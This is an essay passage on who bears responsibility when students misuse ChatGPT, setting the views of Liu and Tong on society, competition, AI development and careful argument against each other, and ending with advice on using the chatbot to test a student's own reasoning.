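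### The tool, the user and the society

As far as anyone has recorded, Liu has not said publicly whether he would blame ChatGPT, the people who use it badly or a society that rewards them for it. His comments on young people in *Thirteen Invitations* concern society. He says that his own generation had a fair chance of succeeding through effort, but that such success is now rare and the young are suffering from a kind of post-holiday syndrome. Many of their expectations have come to nothing, and some now wonder whether they can opt out. He offers this to explain "lying flat" (躺平), the refusal to compete.

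A student who thinks effort is no longer rewarded might use ChatGPT because she has less reason to work on an essay, and one who is still competing might use it to save time. Liu also remarks that people turn problems they can't solve into objects, which gives them a false sense of having solved them. Blaming the chatbot for students' indifference could be an example. But the chatbot's design matters too. An AI tutor that requires the student to give her reasons before it helps leaves her more to do than one that produces two thousand words at once.

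Tong spreads the responsibility among policymakers, developers and users. He and Liu both reject social Darwinism within a society, but they seem to differ on competition between countries. Tong cites Thomas Huxley's warning that people would destroy the bonds that hold them together if they weeded out the weak as a gardener does. But he thinks "survival of the fittest" still helps to explain China's position towards American rivals, and that avoiding backwardness in AI remains an important task, even as the emphasis shifts to contributing to humanity. Liu calls the belief in strength and power an outdated Western idea and a misreading of Darwin, who wrote about the fittest, not the strongest. In a classroom, Tong's advice to avoid backwardness conflicts with his advice to keep thinking when one doesn't have to, because such thinking is slow and a school under pressure to keep the country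 from falling behind will be tempted to reward quick results.

Liu's recorded advice is about arguments between people. He recommends listening to a view until one understands it, even if one does not end up sharing it, and examining all the evidence before trying to win. The student could apply this while still using ChatGPT. She could first write down her own reasons about the car ban, then ask the program for the best case against them, check its figures, and write the essay herself.
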